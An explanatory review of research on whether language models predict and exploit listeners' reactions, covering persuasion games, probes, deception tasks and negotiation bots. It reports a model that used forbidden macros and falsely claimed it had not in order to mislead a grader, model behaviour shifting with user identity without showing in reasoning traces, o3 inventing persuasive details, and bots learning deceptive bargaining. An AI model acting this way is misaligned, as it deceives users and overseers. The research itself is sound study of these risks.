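| Qwen3.5 model (parameters) | Correct maths answers | Follow-ups with greedy decoding | Follow-ups at temperature 1 |
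|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 122 billion | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Larger models were much better at maths but not consistently better at writing the user's reply. With greedy decoding, the Qwen models usually repeated the original question word for word.

The two decoding methods can give very different results because there is only one way to repeat a question exactly but thousands of ways to react to an answer. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to repeating the question and 22% to all follow-ups combined. Greedy decoding would repeat the question every time, while random sampling would produce a follow-up about one time in five. A follow-up rate of zero with greedy decoding therefore shows only that follow-ups are not the model's most likely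 output. The model may still be able to write them.

The other models failed in different ways. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models mostly repeated or paraphrased their own answers, and GLM-4.7 often wrote plans for an answer as though it were still the assistant. Both patterns look more like mistakes about whose turn it is than bad predictions of what a user would think.

The way chat models are trained gives a more basic reason to doubt that these failures show missing information. Developers train them mainly to write the assistant's side of a conversation, and many training examples may end after one answer. Such training does little to make a model write a realistic reaction after the marker, even if the model could describe one when asked. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that training data may explain the low scores, but they consider this part of what the test should reveal, since training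 without reactions would not teach a model to anticipate them. They also limit their claim to what the models write. A model could represent much about the conversation internally and still repeat the question.

Two control experiments support the idea that some of the ability is present but hidden. In one, the researchers removed the last quarter of each answer, or at least 25 tokens. On the maths problems, the follow-up rate rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for gpt-oss-120b, with messages such as requests to complete the answer. The models' parameters had not changed, so the original scores must have understated their abilities. Qwen3.5-27B still wrote no follow-ups. However, a sentence that stops halfway is an obvious cue, and a model can ask for the rest without predicting what anybody believes.

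The other experiment added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of each answer. On an instruction-following test, this raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 1.3% to 25.7%. It changed 99% of GLM-4.7's messages but hardly increased the share of genuine follow-ups, which suggests a model can respond to the wording of an answer without writing a plausible user message.

The researchers also trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to collaborate better over several exchanges. They used about 5,000 examples based on 200 maths problems. One version learned by imitating the assistant's side of these conversations, and another learned by reinforcement from rewards for how well conversations went. Neither was directly trained to write the user's messages.

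| Training | Correct maths answers | Follow-ups, instruction test | Follow-ups, science test | Follow-ups, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

The imitation training raised the follow-up rate most while making the model much worse at maths, so it may have mainly taught the model that conversations continue after an answer, rather than how to anticipate users. The health conversations also suggest this, because even without the added training, the model wrote follow-ups 36.7% of the time when it continued these more natural conversations, compared with 1% or 2% on the test questions.

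A high score would not show that a model predicts users' reactions accurately either, because a follow-up only has to be plausible. The judge accepted one in which gpt-oss-120b continued analysing a molecule, which is an unlikely reaction from a user. Someone who is given the right answer to a maths problem may have nothing to say, so a model that predicted real users perfectly might also write few follow-ups on GSM8K, although it wouldn't repeat the question.

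The test also can't show whether a model predicts the user's reaction while answering. The model writes the user's message after finishing its answer, so it could work out the reaction only then.

### Probes for persuasion

Researchers can probe a model's activity before the other person replies, so a probe could in principle detect a forecast of that person's reaction. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to detect whether one party in a conversation had persuaded the other. They used GPT-4o to generate roughly 100 training conversations for each outcome, and recorded the activity of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed them. They tested the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

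The persuasion probe could identify the moment when an attempt to persuade failed. In one conversation, its estimate of the chance of success dropped sharply when the person refused to donate. The estimate rose again when the two speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes, so it partly reflected politeness rather than agreement.

The timing of the probe's best results suggests that it recognises persuasion rather than predicting it. The charity conversations lasted about 20 turns on average, and the probe was most accurate at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people typically said whether they would give. In a set of artificial conversations, where the decision came in the last turn or two, accuracy stayed low until then. If the model's activity had contained a good forecast that the probe could read, accuracy should have risen before people announced their decisions. The researchers had not trained the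 probe to find a forecast, so the model might still have represented one in another form.

Personality probes predicted refusals earlier. By turns 3 to 5, the researchers could identify a large share of the people who were not persuaded, with few false alarms, by flagging those the probes rated very low in agreeableness or very high in neuroticism. But these predictions were based on a model of the user, not on the effect of a particular message, and some people had already sounded unwilling by then. Because the charity dataset contained few refusals, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 write more, so the probes may have benefited from differences in style between the generated and original text.

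Even if the probe had predicted every outcome in advance, it would not have shown that a persuader forecasts its own effects, because Llama was only reading conversations that other people or models had written. Jaipersaud and colleagues used a separate model for convenience, though they expect the method to be most useful on the model doing the persuading. To test for such forecasts, researchers would have to probe the persuader's activity as it finished each message and compare the probe's prediction with the listener's response.

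Probes may also become unreliable in the conversations where manipulation is most worrying. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. For questions on that topic, the probe now classed false answers as true and true ones as false, while its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. A probe for whether the user trusts the answerer could fail in the same way, working well on ordinary questions but giving the opposite reading after a long conversation about trust.

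### Consistency between speaking and listening

If a language model uses its expectations about listeners when it speaks, its judgements as a speaker and as a listener ought to agree. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) proposes that people use a single model of their conversational partner for both speaking and understanding. A speaker chooses words that the partner is likely to understand correctly, and a listener works out what this particular speaker probably meant. For instance, people describing postcards of New York used place names without explanation when they thought the other person was a New Yorker.

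Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested for a similar connection in 12 language models. They used sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Such a sentence can be true, because people are often unaware of the weather, but it is absurd to assert. The models generally recognised that these sentences were odd, and accepted them much more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

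To find out whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker, the researchers described 12 situations that Robin might be in. In the speaker test, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In the listener test, it received a sentence and rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation. A listener who reasons about the speaker follows the rule

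P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term comes from the speaker test. If a model judges that Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, that term is zero, and the model should rule out the situation when it hears the sentence.

The researchers tested each model with and without written reasoning, and only four of the 24 combinations were fully consistent. In one example of inconsistency, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most of the models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it". As listeners, they inferred that someone who said this might well be in Robin's position. Mistakes like this occurred in 2% to 34% of the relevant situations without reasoning, depending on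 the model family, and in 27% to 58% with reasoning.

Written reasoning probably didn't help because the models used it to recall Moore's paradox. More than 89% of the reasoning traces from Qwen and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name. As in *SimpleToM*, the models gave good answers to one question about a person but did not use them to answer a closely related one.

The result is only indirect evidence about whether models predict how their answers affect users. The experiment tests whether a listener takes the speaker into account, whereas a model predicting the effects of its answer must take the listener into account, and a model might be able to do one but not the other. The sentences are also strange, and Robin is a third party. A more direct experiment would have a model choose between two answers for a user, ask a fresh copy what that user would conclude from each, and compare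 the copy's predictions with the original choice.

### Reasoning traces and what they leave out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning for the supplement question included "this person will stop reading if I start with the trials", the model would have predicted the effect of a possible answer before giving it. Developers can also train models to write such predictions. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict the user's reply to each draft.

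Without such training, a trace may omit even simple facts about the user that affect the answer. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names, e-mail addresses and occupations of 280 users, some real and some invented. The models behaved differently towards some well-known AI researchers, even though the tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5 was 5 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do, and 7 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

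A language model that checked the reasoning traces found an explicit reference to a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The shifts in confidence persisted when the researchers turned off written reasoning, so the shifts did not depend on unreported steps in the trace.

In a comparison of 24 models, newer models generally mentioned the user less often in their traces, although their behaviour still changed. GLM-4.6 referred to the user's identity in 64% of traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

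Zhong and colleagues counted references to who the user was, not predictions of how the user would react, so their figures don't measure how common such predictions are. For Claude Sonnet, they also had only summaries of the reasoning. But if a user's identity can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning trace, a predicted reaction might too. A trace that contains no such prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model made none.

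A prediction of the user's reaction in a model's reasoning trace is better evidence, but it mainly shows that the model can make such predictions. Zheng and colleagues warn that a trace may not reflect the computation behind a judgement. The stated prediction may only be a justification for something the model does out of habit, as may have happened with the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings.

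Descriptions of a model's internal activity can reveal expectations that it never writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a programming task without macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and wrote at the top of its program that it had used none. The descriptions of its activity mentioned someone grading the task and presented this statement as a trick to mislead them. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output.

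This finding comes closest to a predicted reaction, because it concerns how a reader would respond to the model's own output, and it appeared while the model was producing that output. But the reader was a presumed grader rather than a user. Models are scored on very many tasks in training, so they have far more opportunity to learn what graders accept than how a particular user will react to advice about sleep. The finding is also a single example, and the descriptions often contain mistakes. For instance, a passage about Korean history was described as referring to a particular chronicle that does not appear in it.

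The researchers can catch that kind of mistake by reading the passage, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model expected a grader to think. They therefore trust general themes more than specific details, especially when a theme recurs across several tokens.

Researchers can also test a description of a model's internal activity by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, a description of its activity suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into internal activity, and used the difference to steer the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Researchers could edit an expectation about a user in the same way, replacing "this will reassure them" with "this will put them off". They would first have to find such an expectation in a model that was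 answering an ordinary question.

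## Do predictions of the user's reaction shape what models say?

Researchers can test whether a prediction shapes a model's words without looking inside the model, by changing the information it has about the listener and checking whether its words change to suit. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* with MindGames, the persuasion task in which a persuader wins by disclosing some facts and withholding others. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before replying. They later repeated the game with o3, a newer reasoning model, and added human listeners.

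### Winning by leaving things out

The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. In one example, the proposals concern language models, and each may raise, lower or not affect safety and control, the speed of development, and public trust. The target wants more of all three. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C, partly because the target is missing four of the nine facts about the proposals. Two of the missing facts help the persuader: A speeds up development, and C reduces safety and control. The other two are that B speeds up development and raises public trust, and together they would make the target choose B.

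In the example scored below, each effect the target likes adds a point and each effect it dislikes removes one. Suppose the facts the target already has give C one point and the other proposals none.

| What the persuader discloses | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its earlier choice in a tie |
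| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A target that disliked fast development would need different facts, so no single message wins every game. Guessing rarely works either. The persuader needs two of the nine facts, must avoid two others, and can safely mention the remaining five. If it discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, it wins with probability

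(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both useful ones. The highest result is only 7.5%, when n is 6.

In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader sees a list of what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" version, it has to find this out by asking. Moore and colleagues used both versions with three kinds of target. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

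| Target | Target's mind | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% (about 200) | 29% (202) |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% (about 200) | 22% (199) |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

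### Against a bot

The bot always chooses the proposal that scores highest given its values and the facts it has. It answers questions about those values and facts but gives no information unless asked, and rhetoric never changes its values.

When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than chance. The 124 human participants, whose games came from the 2025 study, did much better on average, though their results ranged from no wins to winning every game.

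Human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions per game about what the bot knew or valued and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and disclosed 5.3. In one game that it lost, o3 opened with four facts, including that A would speed up development and raise public trust, both of which the bot disliked. o3 didn't ask about the bot's values until its fourth message, when it could no longer take those facts back. It then argued that A's effect on safety was several times larger than its other effects. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and the bot ignored the argument.

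Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind. They concede that o3 might have failed for other reasons.

One possibility is that o3 is bad at planning over several messages, whatever it understands about minds. The 2025 study provides some evidence from variants of the hidden game played by o1-preview, which had also done badly in the original, winning about 20% of the time. In 20 games per variant, o1-preview won 60% after reading a transcript of a well-played game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn. Even with so few games, the 80% is a clear improvement (95% confidence interval about 58% to 92%). So o1-preview could carry out the plan once the format made the first step obvious. Models without built-in reasoning also asked more questions in these variants but won no more often, so they apparently couldn't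 use the answers.

This weakens the case that reasoning models lack the ability altogether. But a menu that lists "ask" gives away part of what the game is meant to test. In the ordinary game, which has no menu, people got the same instructions as o1-preview, and many of them began by asking. A plain hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences did not help o1-preview much.

Another possibility is that the bot is too unlike a human listener. People normally volunteer relevant information and show whether they have understood, and a model trained on human conversation may rely on this, but the bot gives only stock replies. The bot was just as unhelpful to the human persuaders, but people may adapt more easily to an unhelpful partner for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind.

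Errors by the bot are a less convincing explanation. GPT-4o classified what the persuader had asked or disclosed in each message. When a human checked 74 messages from the three experiments, GPT-4o had missed disclosures in 8 of the 34 that contained any. Such mistakes would lose a persuader some games. But o3 won 65% of its games through the same classifier when it could see the bot's mind, so classification errors can hardly explain why it won only 6% when it couldn't.

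### Using a mind that is already on display

The jump from 6% to 65% is the best evidence in these experiments that information about a listener can change what a model says. The only change was the addition of a list of what the bot knew and valued. Since the winning facts differ from game to game, o3 could not have won so often without choosing at least some of its facts to suit the bot.

In the stories about Mary and the mouldy crisps, models also used a character's mental state much better when it was written out in the prompt, as the target's is in the revealed game.

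o3 might have won by forecasting the bot's choice. The four missing facts can be disclosed in only 16 combinations, counting silence, so a reasoning model could work out the bot's response to each one and pick a combination that leads to A. That would be effect prediction, and the forecast would determine the message. But a simple rule would often give the same result: mention something the target likes about A and something it dislikes about its current favourite, and keep quiet about the third proposal. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by matching facts to preferences in roughly this way.

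The win rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A persuader that follows the rule would do worse in games where mentioning a liked feature of A backfires, for example because it also reminds the target of something about B. Researchers could design such games and ask o3 to predict the target's choice after each possible message. If o3's disclosures followed its predictions even where those predictions were wrong, that would be good evidence that it chose what to disclose based on the effect it expected.

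Humans did slightly worse when the bot's mind was revealed than when it was hidden, though the difference was not significant. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, which is hard for a person and easy for o3. So o3 was good at calculating what to disclose, but it was bad at finding out what it needed for the calculation, and people were better at that.

### Against people

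In the second experiment, the targets were people instead of the bot. Moore and colleagues gave each target a set of values to act on, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and paid a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. When minds were hidden, o3 won 51% of the time and the human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. If persuading people depended on the skill tested with the bot, o3 should have done worse than the human persuaders. When minds were revealed, o3 did clearly better than they did.

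o3 asked very few questions in the hidden games, an average of 0.4 per game. It disclosed 4.4 facts, more than twice as many as the human persuaders.

Moore and colleagues then calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation, given the same disclosures. o3's disclosures in the hidden games would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, which suggests that o3 persuaded people by something other than a well-chosen set of facts. But a low score on this replay can't show that a persuader lacks planning theory of mind, because the persuader may not have needed it. Human persuaders' disclosures would also have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, although people had won 29% of their games against the bot itself.

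The bot's rule for ties explains part of the gap. In the example above, if the persuader discloses only that A speeds up development, A ties with C. The bot stays with C, but a person might switch to A as a courtesy, since they lose nothing by it. The persuader then has no reason to add the second fact, which the bot would have needed in order to switch.

The targets also chose at least as well as the bot would have. They picked the same proposal in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and one that was better for them in the remaining 19%. So most of what counts as successful persuasion here is not obviously manipulation, even though the persuader gained by leaving facts out.

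The third experiment let targets keep their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders could win by changing what people cared about as well as what they knew. o3 won 43% of the hidden games and the human persuaders won 37%, a difference again too small to show which was better. When o3 was given the survey answers, it won 94%.

That last figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games. Moore and colleagues had planned 100 games for each combination of persuader and version, but they excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not match the values assigned to the target or inferred from the survey. This removed half the completed games in the second experiment and about 60% in the third, including more than 70% of o3's.

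o3 looks no worse when the excluded games are put back. It keeps its lead with minds revealed in both experiments, and its lead with minds hidden becomes statistically clear in the third experiment. However, o3's benefit from seeing the survey answers is no longer clear. Some of the restored targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start, so this larger sample isn't a clean test either. The safest conclusion is that o3 persuaded people at least as well as untrained humans did, and the exact figure of 94% should carry little weight.

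### Persuasion without planning theory of mind

Moore and colleagues infer that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. o3 failed the test designed to detect this ability, yet it persuaded people while asking them almost nothing. The researchers suggest that o3 relied on ways of talking associated with success, such as giving a lot of information or repeating familiar arguments on a topic.

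One of the published conversations, about ocean energy, shows what this might look like. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, marine health and local income. When the target asked how proposal B would help marine life, o3 gave details it had made up: slow, shielded turbines, frames that act as artificial reefs, and a fund that spends 2% of the project's revenue on restoring kelp and coral. The target asked several more sceptical questions, got equally specific answers, and chose B.

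A model could produce such details only because raters have rewarded confident replies. But it could also produce them because it predicts that they will reassure a sceptical reader. That prediction would apply to most readers, so the model wouldn't need any information from this particular reader.

Failing the hidden game leaves open whether a model chooses its words by their predicted effect. The game tests whether a persuader can discover one target's unusual values and plan around them. A model that fails lacks planning theory of mind by the standard of MindGames, but it may still predict how a typical person would react to an argument and choose its words accordingly. GPT-4 and its successors are good at predicting average reactions.

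The evidence that o3 succeeded by giving more information is also thin. In the second experiment, o3 kept its advantage when Moore and colleagues controlled for the number of facts disclosed and the length of the messages. Disclosing more facts had no clear relationship with winning, and longer messages were associated with losing.

The experiments confirm that a model's success at persuasion is not evidence that it predicts its effects on users. A poor result in the hidden game also doesn't show that a model is safe to talk to, because many users tell an assistant what they know and want without being asked, which makes the conversation closer to the revealed game. For example, the person asking about the sleep supplement has already mentioned the bad nights and the enthusiastic friend.

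### Choosing actions for their effect on beliefs

Other experiments test whether a model can choose an action because of what it will make someone believe, without involving a conversation with a user. Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2024) is an early example. In some tasks, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains a valuable object, and the model decides where to send him. GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in about 99% of the simple tasks. When the other person expected a lie, GPT-4 misled them about 71% of the time if it first reasoned step by step. These results showed that a language model could pick an action that would create a false belief, but each task offered only two options and resembled many stories in the training text.

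Slater and colleagues set a harder problem in 2026. Their models receive a list of beliefs to create, then move people and objects around a building until the list is satisfied. The characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. One list might require Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model can put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Moving the laptop first would fail because she would never see it in the break room. Some lists combine up to three such goals or involve one character's beliefs about another's.

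Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to six models and to 40 people, who each did 15. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only model to beat the people. The table shows results separately for tasks where every belief is true and tasks that include a false one. The percentages for true beliefs are calculated from the reported variances and differences.

| | True beliefs only | At least one false belief |
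|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| Human participants | 89% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% |

Everyone did better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a positive sign for alignment. That would be an odd reassurance, though, because false beliefs seemed harder to create, rather than something anyone was reluctant to create.

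The two old Haiku models matched GPT-5 at creating true beliefs but almost never created a false one. Creating a false belief is harder because the model has to control what the character misses, not just let the character watch. The gap between true and false beliefs narrowed as models improved, and was only 8 points for GPT-5.

GPT-5's lead over people also needs careful interpretation, because the human participants used a click-and-drag display while the models worked in text, and people had done badly in a text-only pilot. People's results also varied less between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, than those of any model that could do the false-belief tasks.

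Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story and said what the characters believed at the end. If a model creates beliefs by predicting them, it should tend to fail the action version of a task when it fails the question version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed this pattern to a moderate degree, but GPT-5 completed 74 of the 102 false-belief tasks whose question version it had failed. It may have arranged people and objects using shortcuts that don't involve predicting beliefs. But the questions were about a story that somebody else had generated, so GPT-5 could have misread that story and still predicted the effects of its own moves.

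### Newer models and the value of reasoning

o3 dates from April 2025, and later models may do better at the parts of MindGames that it found hard. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models, including the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, on a team game that requires similar skills. The model watches players enter and leave a room while objects move between containers. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can tell a player something or ask a player something, at a cost of half a point, or it can pass for free.

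In Ackerman's test, telling a teammate what is in a bag helps only if the teammate would otherwise get it wrong. A model that predicts the teammate's answer and acts on that prediction should tell when the teammate left before the contents changed, and pass when the teammate saw everything. Models answering without written reasoning tended to tell in both cases. A group of these models that Ackerman retested averaged 64% at choosing correctly between telling and passing, where always making the same choice would score 50%. Yet when Ackerman asked six models directly what the teammate falsely believed, they were right 99.7% of the time.

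*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between literal theory of mind (predicting what others think or do) and functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions). In Ackerman's game, the gap mostly closed when the relevant facts were in the model's context. A written list of what each player knew raised the 64% to 97%. Models that reasoned first could write such a list themselves, and the best of them were almost perfect.

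Lying in this game is a particularly good test of whether a model acts on its forecast. Lying helps against an opponent who knows the truth, but wastes half a point against one who is already mistaken. Ward and colleagues' test for intention follows the same logic. Reasoning models distinguished the two cases much better than models that answered immediately, though Ackerman notes that they might still be matching patterns from stories about deception.

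The newest models lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman suggests that training on character may be the reason. The models may have become less willing to exploit beliefs, so the drop in lying alone doesn't show that they became worse at predicting them.

Another of Ackerman's tasks may help explain o3's trouble with the bot. Sometimes the model has to name the contents, and it should ask its teammate if it left the room too early to know them. Without reasoning, every model, including the newest, performed close to chance. To ask a useful question, a model has to recognise that it is missing information, and a persuader that opens with four facts about a stranger's likely preferences similarly overlooks what it doesn't know. But this can't be the whole explanation, because several recent models solved the task when they reasoned, and o3 reasons by default.

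Models not trained for the task still seem to have difficulty finding out about a particular listener in conversation. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade a simulated person whose reason for resisting was hidden, such as strong beliefs on the subject or a dislike of being pressured. The best of five models without special training, a group that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, won full agreement in 25.8% of 120 scenarios. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model with rewards for shifting the simulated person's attitude, and it won full agreement in 52.5%. The training may have taught the small model to forecast reactions, or only to follow cues that had gone with success, as the habitual answerer does.

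### Given a goal

These results are more consistent than they first appear. In each case, the model could fit its actions to another mind if it had an explicit description of that mind, and did worse if it had to seek one out. o3 did well when it had information about what a listener knew and valued, but failed when it had to discover this itself. GPT-5 did well in a building where it could work out every belief from who had seen what. The models Ackerman tested acted on other players' beliefs once either the researcher or the models themselves, in their reasoning, had written those beliefs down.

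A model that reasons before replying is therefore more likely to choose its words based on a prediction of the user's reaction than one that replies immediately. A model is also more likely to do this when the user's beliefs and goals are already in the conversation or in its memory than when the user is a stranger.

All of these experiments also gave the model a reason to influence somebody. MindGames told the model which proposal to promote, Slater and colleagues listed the beliefs to create, and Ackerman's game awarded points. Someone who asks whether a supplement works gives the model no such instruction. The experiments show that models can choose what they say or do for its effect on a listener, but not how often they do this when they are only asked a question.

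A version of MindGames could come closer to that situation. Researchers would show a model a description of the reader's values, reversed in half the trials, and ask it to explain the three proposals without telling it to promote one. The model might reasonably change its emphasis to cover what the reader cares about. But if it also left out facts that would change the reader's choice, and left out different facts when the description was reversed, it would be steering readers without being told to.

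## What happens when systems choose answers by their predicted effects?

Developers can build effect prediction into a language model as an explicit step instead of waiting for it to appear. They can then remove the step and measure what changes. Researchers were doing this by 2017, with models far smaller than today's.

### Simulating the rest of a negotiation

*Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes bots that bargain in English. Two players have to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, which total 10 for the whole set, and both score 0 if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a small model to imitate them. The model learned to predict both sides of a conversation, so it could also simulate how one might continue.

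The imitating bot gave in too easily. There are only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a counter-offer, so any particular acceptance tends to be more probable. To improve the bot, Lewis and colleagues added "dialogue rollouts", which it runs before every message:

1. The bot samples 10 possible messages.
2. For each one, it writes five imaginary versions of the rest of the conversation, including the partner's lines, up to the final deal.
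3. It works out how many points each deal would give it, and multiplies this by the probability it assigns to that division of the items. If the players end up recording different deals, both get nothing.
4. It averages the five results and sends the message with the highest average.

Suppose the bot could accept an offer worth 5 points or make a counter-offer. If it accepts, all five imaginary conversations end with 5 points. If it makes a counter-offer, three end with 8 points, one with 5 and one with no deal. If we ignore the probabilities in step 3, the average for the counter-offer is (8 + 8 + 8 + 5 + 0)/5 = 5.8, so the bot makes it.

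The bot chooses its message by predicting how its partner will respond. It bases this prediction on what people in the training conversations tended to say next, adjusted for what this partner has said so far. It can't see what the items are worth to its partner.

Lewis and colleagues also trained a bot by reinforcement learning. It practised against a fixed copy of the imitating bot and learned to repeat whatever had led to good deals. It did not simulate anything while it talked, so the experiment compares forecasting with learned habit. The table shows average scores for the bot and its partner, counting failed negotiations as 0.

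| Bot | Against the imitating bot | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 v 5.5 | 4.7 v 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 v 4.2 | 4.3 v 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 v 5.1 | 5.2 v 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 v 4.2 | 4.6 v 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitating bot, reinforcement learning raised scores almost as much as rollouts did. Rollouts added 1.9 points there but only 0.5 against people, probably because they used the imitating bot to simulate the other negotiator. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and the simulation did not capture this. The bot that used both methods averaged 8.0 points when people agreed to a deal, but so many refused that it did no better overall than the imitating bot.

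Other mistakes in the simulation affected what the bots said. They kept rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the imitating bot than on people. Repetition also later swayed Moore, Goodman and colleagues' simulated readers. The bots frustrated people by opening messages with "Deal" and then proposing something different. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model predicted little argument after such messages because they usually came at the end of the human conversations. But people say "deal" because they have already agreed, so a system that treats the word as a cause of agreement will predict an effect that the word doesn't have.

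The bots also learned a deceptive tactic that nobody had programmed. In many conversations, they showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. In one example, two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The bot began by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it offered to give up the books too and keep only the hats. The person accepted, so the bot got 10 points and the person got 6.

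That bot used both methods, so either the rollouts or a trained habit could explain the tactic. Asking for too much at first is also ordinary haggling. Ward and colleagues' test for intention would help here, since researchers could guarantee the bot the hats from the start and see whether it still asked for the books.

### Cicero

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) present a more elaborate system, Cicero, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs. They then submit their moves simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding.

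Cicero has separate parts for planning and for writing. Meta, the company that built it, describes four steps:

1. Cicero predicts what every player will do, based on the board and its conversations.
2. A planning module refines the predictions and picks a move for Cicero. It also picks a move for the player Cicero is about to write to. Out of the moves that player might plausibly make, it chooses the one that is best for Cicero.
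3. A language model writes several candidate messages that fit the two moves.
4. Filters remove candidates that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

The planning module assumes that players try to do well but also behave as people usually do. Slightly simplified, the probability that a player makes move a is

P(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

τ(a) is how likely people are to make the move after a conversation like this one, and Q(a) is how good the move is for the player making it. λ determines how closely the prediction follows ordinary human behaviour. A message can change the prediction only by changing τ.

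Suppose Cicero asks for support from England, which can either support or attack it. Before the request, τ is 0.2 for support and 0.8 for an attack. Attacking is better for England, so the exponential term gives it twice the weight. The predicted probability of support is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 2), or 11%. If the request raises τ for support to 0.7, the prediction rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 2), or 54%. If attacking had 20 times the weight, the same request would raise the prediction to only 10%. Cicero therefore doesn't predict that friendly messages will make players act strongly against their own interests.

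One of Cicero's filters uses these predictions to choose between messages, as Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero samples eight messages. For each one, it recalculates what the recipient would do after receiving it, then estimates how well its own planned move would turn out. If the estimates for the best and worst messages differ enough, Cicero drops the bottom three and picks at random from the other five. The researchers set the threshold so that this would happen in about 15% of cases.

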